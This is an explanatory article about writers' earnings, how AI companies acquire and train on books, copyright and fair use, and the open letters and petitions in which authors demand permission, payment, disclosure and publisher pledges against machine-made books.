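# Creative writers' livelihoods and the open letters against AI training and imitation

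## How writers earn money and how AI companies use their books

Since 2023, novelists, poets, translators and other creative writers have signed open letters, petitions and charters about generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns learned from existing works. In some, they ask AI companies to get permission and pay before using a book. In others, they ask publishers not to sell machine-made books, or governments to defend copyright. The Authors Guild, the main US organisation for published writers, released one of the earliest of these texts in July 2023. According to the Authors Guild (2023), more than 15,000 writers and supporters signed it, including Margaret Atwood, James Patterson and Nora Roberts.

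The signatories object to how AI companies use their books and to the text that the resulting models generate. Companies build large language models, the kind of generative AI that produces text, by training software to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. They have rarely asked permission from the authors whose books are in that collection. The models' output may then compete with those authors' work for readers and fees. Defenders of the companies reply that a model learns from books much as people do, and that writing paid poorly long before generative AI. Judging these arguments requires knowing how writers earn money and what AI companies do with books.

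### Sources of income

A novelist who signs with a traditional publisher usually earns an advance, which is a lump sum paid up front, and royalties, which are a percentage of each sale. The publisher keeps the royalties until they add up to the advance. If the advance is £8,000 and the royalty is 80p a copy, the author receives nothing more until the book has sold 10,000 copies. The literary agent Ed Wood (2026), in *When can writers quit their day job?*, compares the advance to a loan that sales pay back, although an author whose book sells badly does not normally have to return the money. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman, in *Author Income Surveys*, cites an industry estimate that 75 percent of advances at large US publishers are never earned back through royalties. Publishers plan for this, and as a result successful authors earn more per copy than the royalty in their contracts.

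*UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022) reports average royalty rates of about 11 percent on hardbacks, 15 percent on paperbacks and 24 percent on ebooks. Among people who spend at least half their working time writing, the share who had ever received an advance fell from 82 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2022. Nearly a third of all respondents had signed a buy-out, a contract in which the author hands over the whole copyright for a single payment. An author who has done so usually has no royalties to lose and no right left to license to an AI company.

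Self-published authors take on the publisher's risk and keep a larger share. Amazon, the main shop for their books, has long paid 70 percent of the price on ebooks in its middle price band and 35 percent on others. It also runs Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service whose members pay a monthly fee and borrow as many books as they like. Each month Amazon puts a sum into a common pool and divides it by pages read:

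author's payment = pool × (pages read in the author's books ÷ pages read in all books)

If machine-written books come to make up a tenth of the pages subscribers read, a tenth of the pool goes to whoever uploaded them. Human authors lose that money unless Amazon adds to the pool, even if the new books copy nothing from theirs.

Translators and freelance writers live mostly on fees. A publisher typically pays a translator by the length of the text, sometimes with a small royalty, and a magazine or business pays for copy by the word or by the piece. These fees stop when the client finds a cheaper supplier, so translators and freelancers are more exposed than novelists with books in print, who can go on earning from old work.

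Writers also earn smaller amounts from secondary uses of their published work, such as photocopying, cable retransmission and recordings for schools. In Britain the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) collects this money and reports paying writers £46 million in its latest year. Its September 2026 payment divided £12.4 million among 31,569 members, an average of about £394 each. In 2023 the Authors Guild proposed a similar system for AI, a collective licence under which one body would negotiate for many authors, collect the fees and share them out.

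The 2018 edition of the British survey, by the University of Glasgow research centre CREATe, found that publishers supplied 73 percent of the average earnings of people whose main occupation was writing. Lectures and self-publishing supplied 9 percent each, and library lending and ALCS about 3 percent each. Because a few authors earn most of the money, the mean income from publishers was £21,495, while the median, the figure for the writer in the middle, was only £3,720.

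### What the income surveys show

The latest general surveys, by the Authors Guild (2023) in the United States and by Thomas and colleagues in Britain, cover different groups of writers.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Authors Guild, 2023 | Thomas and colleagues, 2022 |
| Respondents | 5,699 | 2,759, of whom 1,104 gave earnings for the latest year |
| Period | 2022 | Tax year 2020/21 |
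| Who counts as a writer | Published authors, including the self-published; 35 percent call themselves full-time | Mainly ALCS members, including academics, journalists and scriptwriters |
| Median | All authors: $2,000 from books, $5,000 with related work. Full-time: $10,000 and $20,000 | £7,000 from self-employed writing, for those who give it at least half their working time |

"Related work" in the American figures includes teaching, editing, speaking and journalism, so a typical full-time author earns half of their writing income from something other than books. Book income also varies widely by genre. Full-time romance authors had a median of $31,725 and literary novelists $5,000. The British figure excludes salaried jobs; the same group's median income from all sources was £21,479.

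Writers' incomes had been falling for years before generative AI could have been a cause. Adjusted for inflation, the British median fell 60 percent, from £17,608 in the 2006 survey to £12,455 in 2014, £11,329 in 2018 and £7,000 in 2022. An earlier release from the Authors Guild gives American medians, not adjusted for inflation, of $12,850 for 2007, $10,500 for 2009, $8,000 for 2014 and $6,080 for 2017. ChatGPT, the first language model to be widely used by the public, came out at the end of November 2022. By then the period covered by the 2022 British survey had ended, and the period covered by the last American survey was eleven months in. The British period also fell during the pandemic.

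Other possible causes include falling royalties and publishers' preference for blockbusters, both of which the Authors Guild blamed, according to Locus' *Author Income Survey* (2019). More recently, the Guild found that regular readers had bought new only 19 percent of the print books and ebooks they read in the previous month. They got 29 percent from libraries and another 6 percent through subscriptions, many of which pay the author a fraction of what a sale would.

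The size of the fall is less certain, especially in the United States. A quarter of the respondents to the 2018 American survey reported no writing income at all, which lowers the median. Friedman points out that without them, the income of full-time authors had risen 13 percent since 2013. Friedman also objects that the surveys mix hobbyists with professionals, rely on memory and reach different people each time. Thomas and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They warn against reading too much into comparisons between samples, and limit their own to people who spend at least half their time writing. American incomes had even begun to rise before AI arrived. Publishers Weekly's *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (2023) reported that median book income, after inflation, was 9 percent higher in 2022 than in 2018, with full-time authors up 20 percent and part-time authors down 4 percent.

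The campaigners' use of these numbers needs checking. In June 2026 the Authors Guild gave the full-time medians of $10,000 and $20,000 and said they were down roughly 42 percent since 2009. But that percentage matches the fall between 2009 and 2017 in the median for all authors, full-time and part-time together. Low pay is well established in both the United States and Britain, and a long decline is well supported in Britain. Neither survey has a successor covering the years since AI text became common. In June 2026 the Guild still described its 2023 survey as its last, and Wood was still quoting the £7,000 figure that November.

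### One novel inside an AI company

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes in some detail how the company used books. This section follows Bartz's thriller *The Lost Night* because Anthropic held both pirated and purchased copies of it. The judge found that at least one work by each plaintiff went through every stage described below, but did not say which works.

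AI companies can obtain books by pirating, buying or licensing them, and Anthropic started with piracy. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen, a shadow library (a website that offers pirated books). In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another shadow library. *The Lost Night* was in all three collections. From 2024 Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic also wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, although another large technology company soon reached a licensing deal with a major publisher.

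A writer may object that the company made a digital copy of the book without permission. If that copy came from a shadow library, the company did not even buy the book.

Engineers then chose books from this store and copied them again for training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers using a collection of works. They made a working copy of each book and stripped out headers, page numbers and other clutter. Software turned the cleaned text into tokens, short runs of characters that are each assigned a number. Training copied the tokens many more times.

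The technical chapter of the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains how training works. A new model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, which start out random, so its output is gibberish. The training software gives it examples, compares its answers with the right ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is whatever comes next. A sentence of *The Lost Night* therefore leads to many small corrections, among trillions of others.

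The court record gives some support to the objection to training. Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' for the quality of their prose. The judge noted that the company could have trained its models without them, but only by spending more, for instance on staff writers to produce good examples. The books had commercial value to the company, and their authors received none of it.

The public sees a model's output, the text it produces in answer to a request. The plaintiffs argued that the models had memorised their books almost word for word, and the judge accepted this for the purposes of the ruling. However, Anthropic had placed software between the model and the user to filter the answers, and the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. The remaining complaints are about imitation and competition. Imitation is output that reproduces an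 author's manner without copying particular sentences. Developers can train a finished model specifically for this by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small chosen set of texts, such as one author's books. On competition, the judge accepted that Claude could help weaker writers produce books as well written as the plaintiffs' and in the same categories, whether or not those books resembled any one author's work.

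Resolving one of these grievances may not resolve the others. A company that licenses every book it uses addresses the complaints about copying and training, but its model can still compete with the authors the company paid.

### What copyright covers

Copyright gives authors control over copies and adaptations of a work's expression, meaning its words and the particular way it develops a story. It does not protect ideas, methods or principles. Anyone may write a thriller about a woman who re-examines a friend's death ten years later, as in Bartz's *The Lost Night*, but they would need permission to reprint the book's chapters. Style is generally not protected either, so the law helps writers more against copying than against imitation.

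The US doctrine of fair use allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors together: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the original's market or value. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) quotes the Copyright Office's view that training on a large and varied collection "will often be transformative". The judge in Bartz's case went further and held that the training was fair use, but refused to excuse the pirated library.

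Much of the argument now concerns the fourth factor, under which the Copyright Office discusses lost sales, lost licensing opportunities and market dilution. Market dilution is the loss to existing works when large numbers of new works compete for the same readers without copying them. A pirate edition of *The Lost Night* would take sales directly from Bartz, and a thousand AI-generated thrillers might also take sales from her because readers have limited time. Opponents of counting this loss argue that human rivals take sales from her in the same way and nobody thinks it unlawful. Supporters reply that the AI-generated books exist only because a company first copied her book, along with millions of others. The Authors Guild's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an "explosion" of more presentable AI books on Amazon during 2025, especially in how-to, self-help and genre fiction, but gives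 no count.

European Union copyright law relies on specific exceptions rather than a general fair-use doctrine. A 2019 directive created two for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text to find patterns. For scientific research, research organisations and institutions such as libraries may mine any work they can lawfully access, even if the rightsholder objects. Everyone else, including AI companies, may mine lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right, which for online material requires a machine-readable notice. Britain left the EU without adopting the directive, and its own exception covers only non-commercial research. In late 2024 the British government proposed a commercial exception similar to the EU's, which the Authors Guild called an "unjustifiable transfer of wealth" to the technology sector.

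The European rule for companies is an opt-out, which allows them to use a work unless its rightsholder has objected. Under an opt-in, a company may use a work only if the rightsholder has agreed beforehand. Most authors will never send a notice, so most books end up in the collection under an opt-out but not under an opt-in. An opt-out also requires authors to know about the rule and attach the notice wherever a copy might turn up, and a notice on a publisher's website has no effect on the copy on LibGen. Some of those who wrote to the Copyright Office argued, however, that no developer could obtain licences for the volume and variety of text that a leading model needs.

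### The main letters and petitions

By October 2026 the Society of Authors, the Guild's British counterpart, had also launched an Ethical AI Charter and withdrawn from it about a week later when members protested, as The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* reported. The principal letters, statements and petitions went to these addressees:

- July 2023, Authors Guild letter: the chief executives of AI companies including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft.
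- October 2024, Statement on AI Training: no named addressee.
- March 2025, Society of Authors letter: Lisa Nandy, the UK culture secretary.
- May 2025, letter from British writers, musicians and other artists: Keir Starmer, then UK prime minister.
- Mid-2025, Authors Guild petition: the US Congress.
- June 2025, *Against AI*: the large US publishing houses.
- Open by September 2026, petition promoted on the Writers' Guild of Great Britain's *Writers and AI* page: the UK Parliament.

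## The demand that AI companies ask permission and pay

In most of the letters to AI companies and governments, the signatories ask that companies get the rightsholder's permission and pay before training a model on a book. They usually give two arguments together. The first is that using a person's work without asking wrongs that person even if they lose no money. The second is that companies take books without paying and use them to build a competitor to the authors, so fewer people can afford to write. A government can satisfy one argument without satisfying the other. In late 2026 Australian ministers were considering schemes under which AI companies would pay for books without asking the authors, and writers' organisations opposed them.

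### The Authors Guild letter of 2023

Michigan Public (2023) reported that nearly 8,000 authors had signed the Authors Guild's letter by 17 July 2023, and the Los Angeles Times' *9,000 authors rebuke AI companies* reported more than 9,000 soon afterwards. By late September, the Authors Guild counted more than 15,000 signatories, including writers' "supporters".

The Dramatists Guild, which represents American playwrights, reprinted the letter's main passages when it invited its members to sign. The signatories describe their books as food for AI systems, "endless meals for which there has been no bill". They argue that companies spending billions of dollars on AI should also pay the writers, without whose books the technology would be "banal and extremely limited".

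They also make two legal points, which the Los Angeles Times quotes. They read *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's reworking of a photograph, as weakening any fair-use defence for a highly commercial product, and they predict that "no court would excuse copying illegally sourced works as fair use". The judge in Andrea Bartz's case later agreed with them about Anthropic's pirated library but disagreed about the training.

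The letter ends with three demands:

1. Companies should obtain permission to use copyrighted material in their generative AI programs.
2. They should pay writers fairly for past and continuing use of their works in those programs.
3. They should pay writers fairly for the use of their works in AI output, "whether or not the outputs are infringing under current law".

Permission and payment for training are the ordinary terms of a copyright licence, and whether training needs a licence is a question for the courts. The third demand, for payment even when the output infringes nothing, goes beyond copyright. Bartz could already sue if a model printed a chapter of *The Lost Night*. The demand also covers a new thriller in her style that repeats none of her sentences, although a human novelist who wrote that thriller would owe her nothing. The signatories complain that AI systems mimic their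 "language, stories, style, and ideas", but copyright generally protects neither style nor ideas.

Taken literally, the demand would require a new right, and it is hard to see why such a right should bind software and not human imitators. The demand can also be read more modestly, as a way of setting the price of training. If a company needs permission to train on a novel, the novelist can ask for any terms, including a share of the revenue from output, much as a royalty rises with sales. Novelists could insist on such terms only if the law required permission. The Guild's proposed collective licence fits this modest reading. It would cover past uses of books, and future uses only if the author or other rightsholder opted in. The letter has no formula for dividing the money when one answer draws on millions of books.

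The three demands do not include credit, although the signatories object to the lack of it and the Guild's president, Maya Shanbhag Lang, called consent, credit and compensation "a must". British organisations included credit in their own letters the following year.

### What later campaigns added

In May 2024 members of the Society of Authors voted for a resolution stating that they did not consent to AI developers using their works. That August the society wrote to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Apple and Meta on behalf of its more than 12,000 members. The letter, The Bookseller reported, put the companies on "express notice" that members had not authorised the use of their works, and gave them seven days to acknowledge it and 21 days to answer it properly. The society asked the companies to identify the works they had used, to seek permission in future, to pay for past and future uses, and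 to credit authors. It also asked them to remove, on request, any work they had used without permission, and to prove that they had done so.

The Creators' Rights Alliance, a coalition whose member bodies represent more than 500,000 people in the creative industries, had sent a similar letter earlier that month. The law firm Lewis Silkin sets out both letters clause by clause, and the alliance's goes further in some respects. It asked companies to remove unauthorised works without waiting for individual requests, to seek assurances, when a publisher licenses a whole catalogue, that each author had specifically agreed, and to accept that creators may refuse on "ethical and/or economic grounds".

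The catalogue clause covers a case that the simpler demand for a licence misses. A publisher that has bought out an author's copyright can license the book without consulting the author. In July 2024 academics criticised the publisher Taylor & Francis for selling access to their research in a $10 million partnership with Microsoft, even though Microsoft had paid the rightsholder for permission.

Removal is the hardest of these requests to carry out. A company can quickly delete a book from its files, but training has already spread the book's influence across billions of the model's weights, and no group of weights holds that book alone. The sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the book. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that require less computation, but an author would still need some way to check the result.

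Lewis Silkin suggests that the letters may also have been meant to reserve members' rights under the European Union's text and data mining exception. That would spare thousands of authors from objecting one by one. However, a letter to a head office may not count as the machine-readable notice that the exception requires for online material.

The *Statement on AI Training*, from October 2024, is much shorter, at one sentence. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had held a senior post at the AI company Stability AI, started it. The signatories call unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and say it "must not be permitted". More than 30,000 people had signed by 25 October, according to the Authors Guild (2024), and the British Copyright Council later put the number at over 31,000. They included musicians, artists and actors as well as writers.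 The statement is easy to agree on because it leaves out credit, back payment, removal and style. It also objects only to "unlicensed" use, so a publisher's licence would satisfy it even if the author did not know about the deal.

Writers cannot refuse or charge for a use of their work unless they know about it, and companies rarely publish lists of the books they train on. The Creators' Rights Alliance therefore petitioned the UK government for a legal duty of disclosure. *New UK petition calls for greater transparency on AI "training data"*, an article on the comics news site downthetubes, reported that developers would have to name the copyrighted works they used to train generative AI, in enough detail for creators to find their own work, enforce their rights and negotiate a licence. The petition closed on 29 October 2026.

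In March 2026 nearly 10,000 authors, including Kazuo Ishiguro, Malorie Blackman and Richard Osman, put their names to *Don't Steal This Book*, another of Newton-Rex's projects. Its pages are blank apart from the authors' names. The campaign gave away copies at the London Book Fair, a week before the government was due to report on AI and copyright. The authors asked ministers not to legalise what they call theft, in particular through the opt-out, which Euronews (2026) described as the government's main proposal. In *Ten thousand authors protest AI theft with publication of empty book*, the newsletter writer Lovelace quotes the back cover's prediction of "empty pages, writers without pay, and readers deprived of the next book".

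Publishers also backed the book, including Penguin Random House UK and Oxford University Press, which announced its support in *Emphasizing our expertise and community at London Book Fair 2026* (2026). In 2024, Oxford University Press had confirmed that it had made deals with AI companies or was considering them. Its support is consistent with that, because the campaign opposes taking books without a licence but does not object to selling licences.

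Australian writers have signed several such texts in 2026. In the spring, creative workers told Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X that their work was "not a free input to be fed into your machines", according to Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026). They demanded payment for future use and compensation for past use. In July, more than 7,000 songwriters, authors, journalists and others signed a letter to the Australian government, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026). The organisations behind the letter wanted the "right to say yes or no" and "to be paid when the answer is yes".

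In November, the music-rights body APRA launched *Not AI's to Take* with the Australian Society of Authors and other supporters. The campaign's page, *Protect Australian Creativity* (2026), argues that AI companies should need permission and "agreed payment" before using Australian work. It asks members of parliament to keep existing copyright protections in place before making any changes. By mid-November the petition had 1,339 signatures, far fewer than the July letter. The page also carries a poll, which 211 people had taken, but the answers will reveal little about public opinion because all three questions invite a yes and the respondents are visitors to a campaign site.

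### Consent without payment, and payment without consent

The Australian petition uses the word "agreed" to oppose a particular kind of scheme. According to an October 2026 letter from a coalition including the News/Media Alliance (2026), ministers were reportedly considering giving AI developers legal protection for using copyrighted works if they paid into a fund or reached a set number of deals with rightsholders. Another option was a form of extended collective licensing, in which a licence can also cover rightsholders who never joined the body that negotiated it. The coalition objected that these schemes would reverse the default, letting companies use works first and leaving owners to object afterwards. It also argued that the schemes would lower the price of licences, because a company that can use a book anyway has little reason to bargain over it.

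The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) reminded the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, of his statement in July that artists' control includes "control of the price and value of their work". Foreign writers also had a stake. The Creators’ Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) points out that the law of the country where the copying happens applies. A company could therefore train in Australia on British or American novels. All 23 alliance members signed the letter, and the Authors Guild asked its own members to sign a statement against the plans.

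The case for consent is strongest where training resembles uses that authors already control. A novelist who sells a book to a British publisher can keep the film and foreign rights, and can refuse an adaptation without showing that it would reduce sales. In *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a romance novelist made this comparison, saying that AI use might be like signing away foreign rights and so a matter for the contract. Other writers in the study had reasons for refusing that payment would not resolve. One fantasy novelist hoped to keep improving and did not want their old books used for training, for fear of staying "stuck in that same voice". An essayist described a colleague whose book recounts an assault. Models trained on the book now retain what the colleague wrote about the attacker, which the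 essayist compared to a haunting.

But authors do not control every use of a published book. Readers may learn from it, critics may quote it and rivals may imitate its style, all without asking. Many of the interviewees valued this freedom, and one called their own work "a link in the creative chain". Anyone making the consent argument must therefore explain why training is more like film adaptation than like reading. The writers answer that people who borrow from them have read the book and usually admire it, while a company copies it whole, along with millions of others, to make a commercial product. Defenders of fair use accept most of that description but deny that it settles whether companies need permission. The argument from foreign rights is strongest when a company seeks out a particular author's books for their quality, and weaker when a book is one of millions copied in bulk and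 hardly affects the result.

The economic argument is that free books make a model cheaper to build, and customers then use the model to produce text they would otherwise have paid a writer for. As a result, the argument goes, writers' sales and fees fall, some writers give up, and readers lose the books those writers would have written. The Australian Society of Authors says authors are "subsidising the business costs of billion dollar tech companies", whose products then shrink the authors' own market. The novelist Nora Roberts, supporting the Guild's letter, said, "If writers aren't paid to write, they can't afford to write."

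Evidence against any step in this argument could undermine it. The campaigners' figures for falling incomes mostly predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show that AI has caused a loss. They do suggest that many writers have so little money to spare that even a modest loss might drive some of them out of the profession.

The argument also combines two kinds of loss. One is the licence fee the company should have paid, which an author can claim only if the company used their book. The other is business lost to AI text, which can happen to any author, even if no AI company has used their books.

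### Four cases

Changing one fact and checking what remains of each complaint shows how far the two arguments depend on each other. Suppose a romance novelist earns $30,000 a year from her books. An AI company gets permission for either every book it trains on or none of them, and her income from sales either falls to $20,000 because of AI-generated romances or stays the same. Any fee for the training is counted separately.

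| | Her income falls | Her income holds |
|---|---|---|
| Company trained without permission | Both complaints survive | The consent complaint survives, with a claim for the unpaid fee |
| Company trained with permission | Only the complaint about competition survives | Neither survives |

A novelist whose income fell after an AI company took her books has suffered everything the letters describe, but it is hard to connect her loss to her own books. Gero and colleagues give the training data of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, as about 700 gigabytes of text. A novel of 100,000 words is about 0.6 megabytes, or a little under a millionth of that. If the company had left out only her novels, the flood of AI romances would have been much the same. The damage comes from the company's use of many authors' books together, which is a good reason for authors to bargain together. A payment proportional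 to her share of the data would be tiny; one journalist in Gero and colleagues' study imagined being owed 23 cents and did not want the cheque.

If the company took her books but her income held, her complaint about consent is just as strong. She could also claim the fee she would have charged, if somebody would have paid it. Many real writers are in roughly this position because they have little writing income to lose. One poet told Gero and colleagues about making $20 from poetry in a lifetime. In the survey by the British licensing body ALCS, 51 percent of respondents who had stopped writing were still concerned about AI training on their work, though some may have been thinking of royalties from old books.

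The hardest case for the letters is one in which the company asks every writer for permission and a writer's income falls anyway. Suppose a romance author refuses, and the company trains only on books by romance authors who agreed. The company hasn't used her work, so she has no complaint about consent and is owed no fee, but competition from the model still reduces her income by $10,000. The company has fully met the demands for permission and for payment for training, yet she is no better off than if it had ignored them. Her remaining objection is to competition from machines, and she would have to explain why it deserves more sympathy than an objection to competition from people.

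It is also unclear whether authors could prevent this outcome by refusing. Suppose a developer needs 50,000 novels and 500,000 authors could each supply one. The developer offers $1,000 a book, and the finished model will cost every novelist $5,000 in lost sales. An author who accepts ends up $4,000 worse off, while one who refuses ends up $5,000 worse off because the developer asks someone else. Each author who gets an offer therefore does better by accepting it, even though all of them end up poorer. Some ALCS members saw the danger, and one wrote, "I do not want to train AI to take my job". A body negotiating for all the authors could hold out for more than $5,000 each or turn the developer down, but only if the developer could not find enough good text elsewhere.

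The Guild's third demand makes more sense as a response to competition from AI than as a claim about copyright. A payment that rises with a model's output would grow as the competition grew, unlike a single fee for training. But it would still go only to authors whose books the company used, so a novelist who refused permission would get nothing.

In the remaining case, the company has permission and the writer's income does not fall. She may dislike AI for its energy use or its effect on culture, but she has no further claim under the arguments for permission and pay.

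### How far the letters speak for writers

Signature totals are a poor guide to what writers think. People who disagree do not sign, the same person may sign several texts, and some of the largest totals include musicians and actors. The Society of Authors could cite a members' vote, which is better evidence. Some authors' organisations oppose the demand for permission and payment. The Authors Alliance, which represents authors who write for the public benefit, told the US Copyright Office that most training is fair use and that licensing it would be impractical and bad policy.

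ALCS's *A Brave New World?* is the largest survey on these questions. ALCS emailed its members, publicised the survey on social media and received 13,574 responses between 27 June and 16 August 2024. Writers submitted 97 percent of the responses, and representatives of literary estates submitted the rest.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know, not sure or "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should you be asked for permission if AI models are trained on your work? | 91% | 3% | 7% |
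| Would you want compensation for past training? | 92% | 3% | 4% |
| Are you worried about AI copying or mimicking your style? | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| Would you join a scheme if ALCS secured payment for training and individual licences were not viable? | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| Would you support a licence to use works in prompts? | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Would you support a licence to use works for training? | 48% | 17% | 35% |

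Respondents overwhelmingly supported being asked, but that does not mean they would agree to training. Publishers Weekly summarised the survey as showing that authors were not necessarily opposed to training if they gave permission and received pay and credit. The last two rows of the table are a better test of that summary, and fewer than half of respondents said they would support a training licence.

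In the ALCS survey, 81 percent of respondents said they would take a share of money that ALCS had already secured, and 48 percent said they would be happy to support a licence that allows the training. ALCS put the first figure in its executive summary and the second only in the data tables at the back. So at least 4,500 people, a third of all respondents, said yes to joining a payment scheme but not to a training licence. Some of them may have reasoned that if companies were going to use their books anyway, they might as well be paid. One member wrote that payment could only be "compensation for theft, not an implied retrospective licence".

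The respondents were not a cross-section of creative writers. Authors made up 36 percent and academics 30 percent, while only 290 poets and 134 translators took part. Writing was the main occupation of 40 percent, and 43 percent of the writers were 65 or older. The academics probably lowered the overall level of concern, since 68 percent of them were concerned about training on their work, compared with 74 percent of authors and 82 percent of scriptwriters and journalists. Self-Publishing Advice, a site for independent authors, notes that ALCS exists to collect licence fees, so members who answer its surveys are likely to be interested in them. If that skewed the sample towards people who like licensing, the lukewarm support for a training licence is even more surprising.

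The survey also supports the campaign for disclosure. When ALCS asked respondents whether AI models had been trained on their work, 77 percent did not know. Of the 1,046 who believed their work had been used, only 73 said they or their publisher had given permission. Several publishers struck deals with AI companies during 2024, so that number may have risen since.

Gero and colleagues studied writers' reasons by interviewing 33 writers in the United States and Canada, including novelists, poets, essayists, journalists and fan fiction writers, for about an hour each. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, cold emails, writers' forums and referrals from earlier interviewees. They sought variety, for example by including people who regularly used AI in their own writing, and revised their questions five times as new themes came up. A study like this can show what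 kinds of view exist, but cannot measure how common each one is.

Many of the interviewees expressed views similar to those in the letters. They saw training without consent or pay as disrespectful to writing as skilled work, and those who earned most of their income from writing were the most likely to insist on being paid. But six felt ambivalent or positive about models learning from their books, because they believed in making writing freely available for others to learn from. One novelist who had never used a language model thought that having influenced one was "probably" their place in history. Some writers from racial groups that are poorly represented in AI output wanted models to be trained on their work for that reason.

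The economic argument was also less important to the interviewees than it is in the letters. They worried about the profession, particularly newcomers, but few expected to lose money themselves. Most thought language models did not write well enough to compete with them directly. Models have improved a great deal since the paper appeared in September 2024, so writers might well answer differently today.

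Several interviewees said they would agree to training under conditions that the letters hardly mention. They would give their work to a non-profit project, or to a model that helped people learn to read. One poet wanted to know what the model was for before deciding. The fantasy novelist would have considered agreeing if nobody could use the model to compete with their books, but thought this "an impossible ask" because users would lie about what they were writing. Another interviewee thought a grant or a tax to offset the disruption would be fairer than a tiny payment to every author.

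These conditions suggest that for many writers the main issue is who controls the technology. Opposition to AI in general seems less widespread. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports a survey of British novelists in which 80 percent agreed that AI benefits parts of society. When Gero and colleagues asked writers whom they trusted to represent their interests, most said they would trust only other writers. Some relied on their agents, and none named governments, publishers or technology companies.

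## The demand that publishers refuse machine-made books

Permission and payment would still leave writers competing with AI, and some writers want publishers to refuse machine-made books. They made this demand in *Against AI*, an open letter that the literary website Lit Hub published on 27 June 2025. It is addressed to the five largest US publishers (Penguin Random House, HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster, Hachette Book Group and Macmillan) and "all other publishers of America". The signatories want publishers to pledge that they "will never release books that were created by machines".

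The first 70 signatories include some of the best-selling novelists in the United States, such as Colleen Hoover and Emily Henry, and literary novelists such as Lauren Groff and Karen Russell. Benjamin Dreyer, a former copy chief at Random House, and Julia Whelan, a novelist and audiobook narrator, also signed. One of the organisers was Rioghnach Robinson, who writes young adult fiction as Riley Redgate. Veltman (2025) reported in *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* that more than 1,100 people added their names in less than 24 hours. The romance novelist Jasmine Guillory, one of the first 70, said in an interview that thousands more authors had joined within a week (Ideastream, *More than 70 writers send open letter about AI to literary publishers*, 2025).

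The letter came out days after judges ruled for Anthropic in Andrea Bartz's case and for Meta in a similar one. Robinson told Veltman that publishers were the next and "possibly last" line of defence. Authors also have more power over publishers than over AI companies. A novelist usually has no contract with OpenAI, which may already hold copies of her books, but a publisher needs her next book and she can refuse to sell it except on her terms. The signatories hint at this when they write that their future contracts will reflect their beliefs "to every extent possible", though they do not threaten to withhold books. Hoover could insist on such terms far more easily than a first-time novelist with a single offer. Guillory expects powerful authors to win them first and newcomers to benefit later.

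The signatories treat publishers as fellow victims of AI companies, which may be too hopeful. Dan Sinykin, who wrote a book on publishing conglomerates, told WIRED that executives at the five big publishers "have more in common with the C-suites at other major American companies" than with their own editors and translators (quoted in Parekh 2026, *AI*).

### The seven pledges

Most of the seven pledges apply only to AI built on stolen work. The last column shows whether each pledge would still bind a publisher using a fully licensed model, meaning one whose developer had asked and paid everyone whose work went into it.

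| Subject | What the publisher would promise | Binding with a licensed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Not to publish, "openly or secretly", books written using AI tools that stole from its authors | No |
| Invented authors | Not to invent authors to promote AI-generated books, or let human authors publish such books under pseudonyms | Unclear |
| Design | Not to use AI built on artists' stolen work to design any part of a book | No |
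| Staff | Not to replace any employee "wholly or partially" with AI tools | Yes |
| New posts | Not to create jobs overseeing writing or art from AI built on stolen work | No |
| Job descriptions | Not to turn current employees into monitors of such AI | No |
| Audiobooks | To hire only human narrators, in place of AI ones built on "stolen voices" | Unclear |

A publisher that used a licensed model to write thrillers could print them under the first pledge, generate their covers under the third, and hire someone to supervise the output under the fifth. The second pledge is harder to interpret because the condition about stolen work comes at the end of a two-part sentence. It may limit only the part about pseudonyms, not the part about invented authors. If so, the publisher could sell the thrillers but could not credit them to an imaginary novelist.

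The fourth pledge, on staff, has no condition about theft, so the publisher could not give its copy-editor's work even to a licensed model. It would also stop the publisher from turning the copy-editor's job into checking the model's corrections, which the sixth pledge alone would allow. The seventh begins "In all circumstances", which suggests a ban on every synthetic voice, but a publisher could argue that a voice is not stolen if a narrator has sold the right to copy it.

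Read literally, the pledges protect a publisher's employees better than its authors. A company could release any number of novels generated by a licensed model as long as it kept its staff. The fourth pledge covers only employees, so it excludes the freelancers who do much of the copy-editing and cover design in publishing. The letter does not mention translators, although Guillory gave publishers' use of AI translation as one of her reasons for signing. A machine-translated novel might count as a book "written using" AI under the first pledge, but that would depend on how the publisher interpreted it.

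Publishers could also dispute the word "stolen", which the signatories use for work taken "without our consent, without payment". After the ruling in Bartz's case, a publisher could argue that a model trained on purchased copies was not trained on stolen work.

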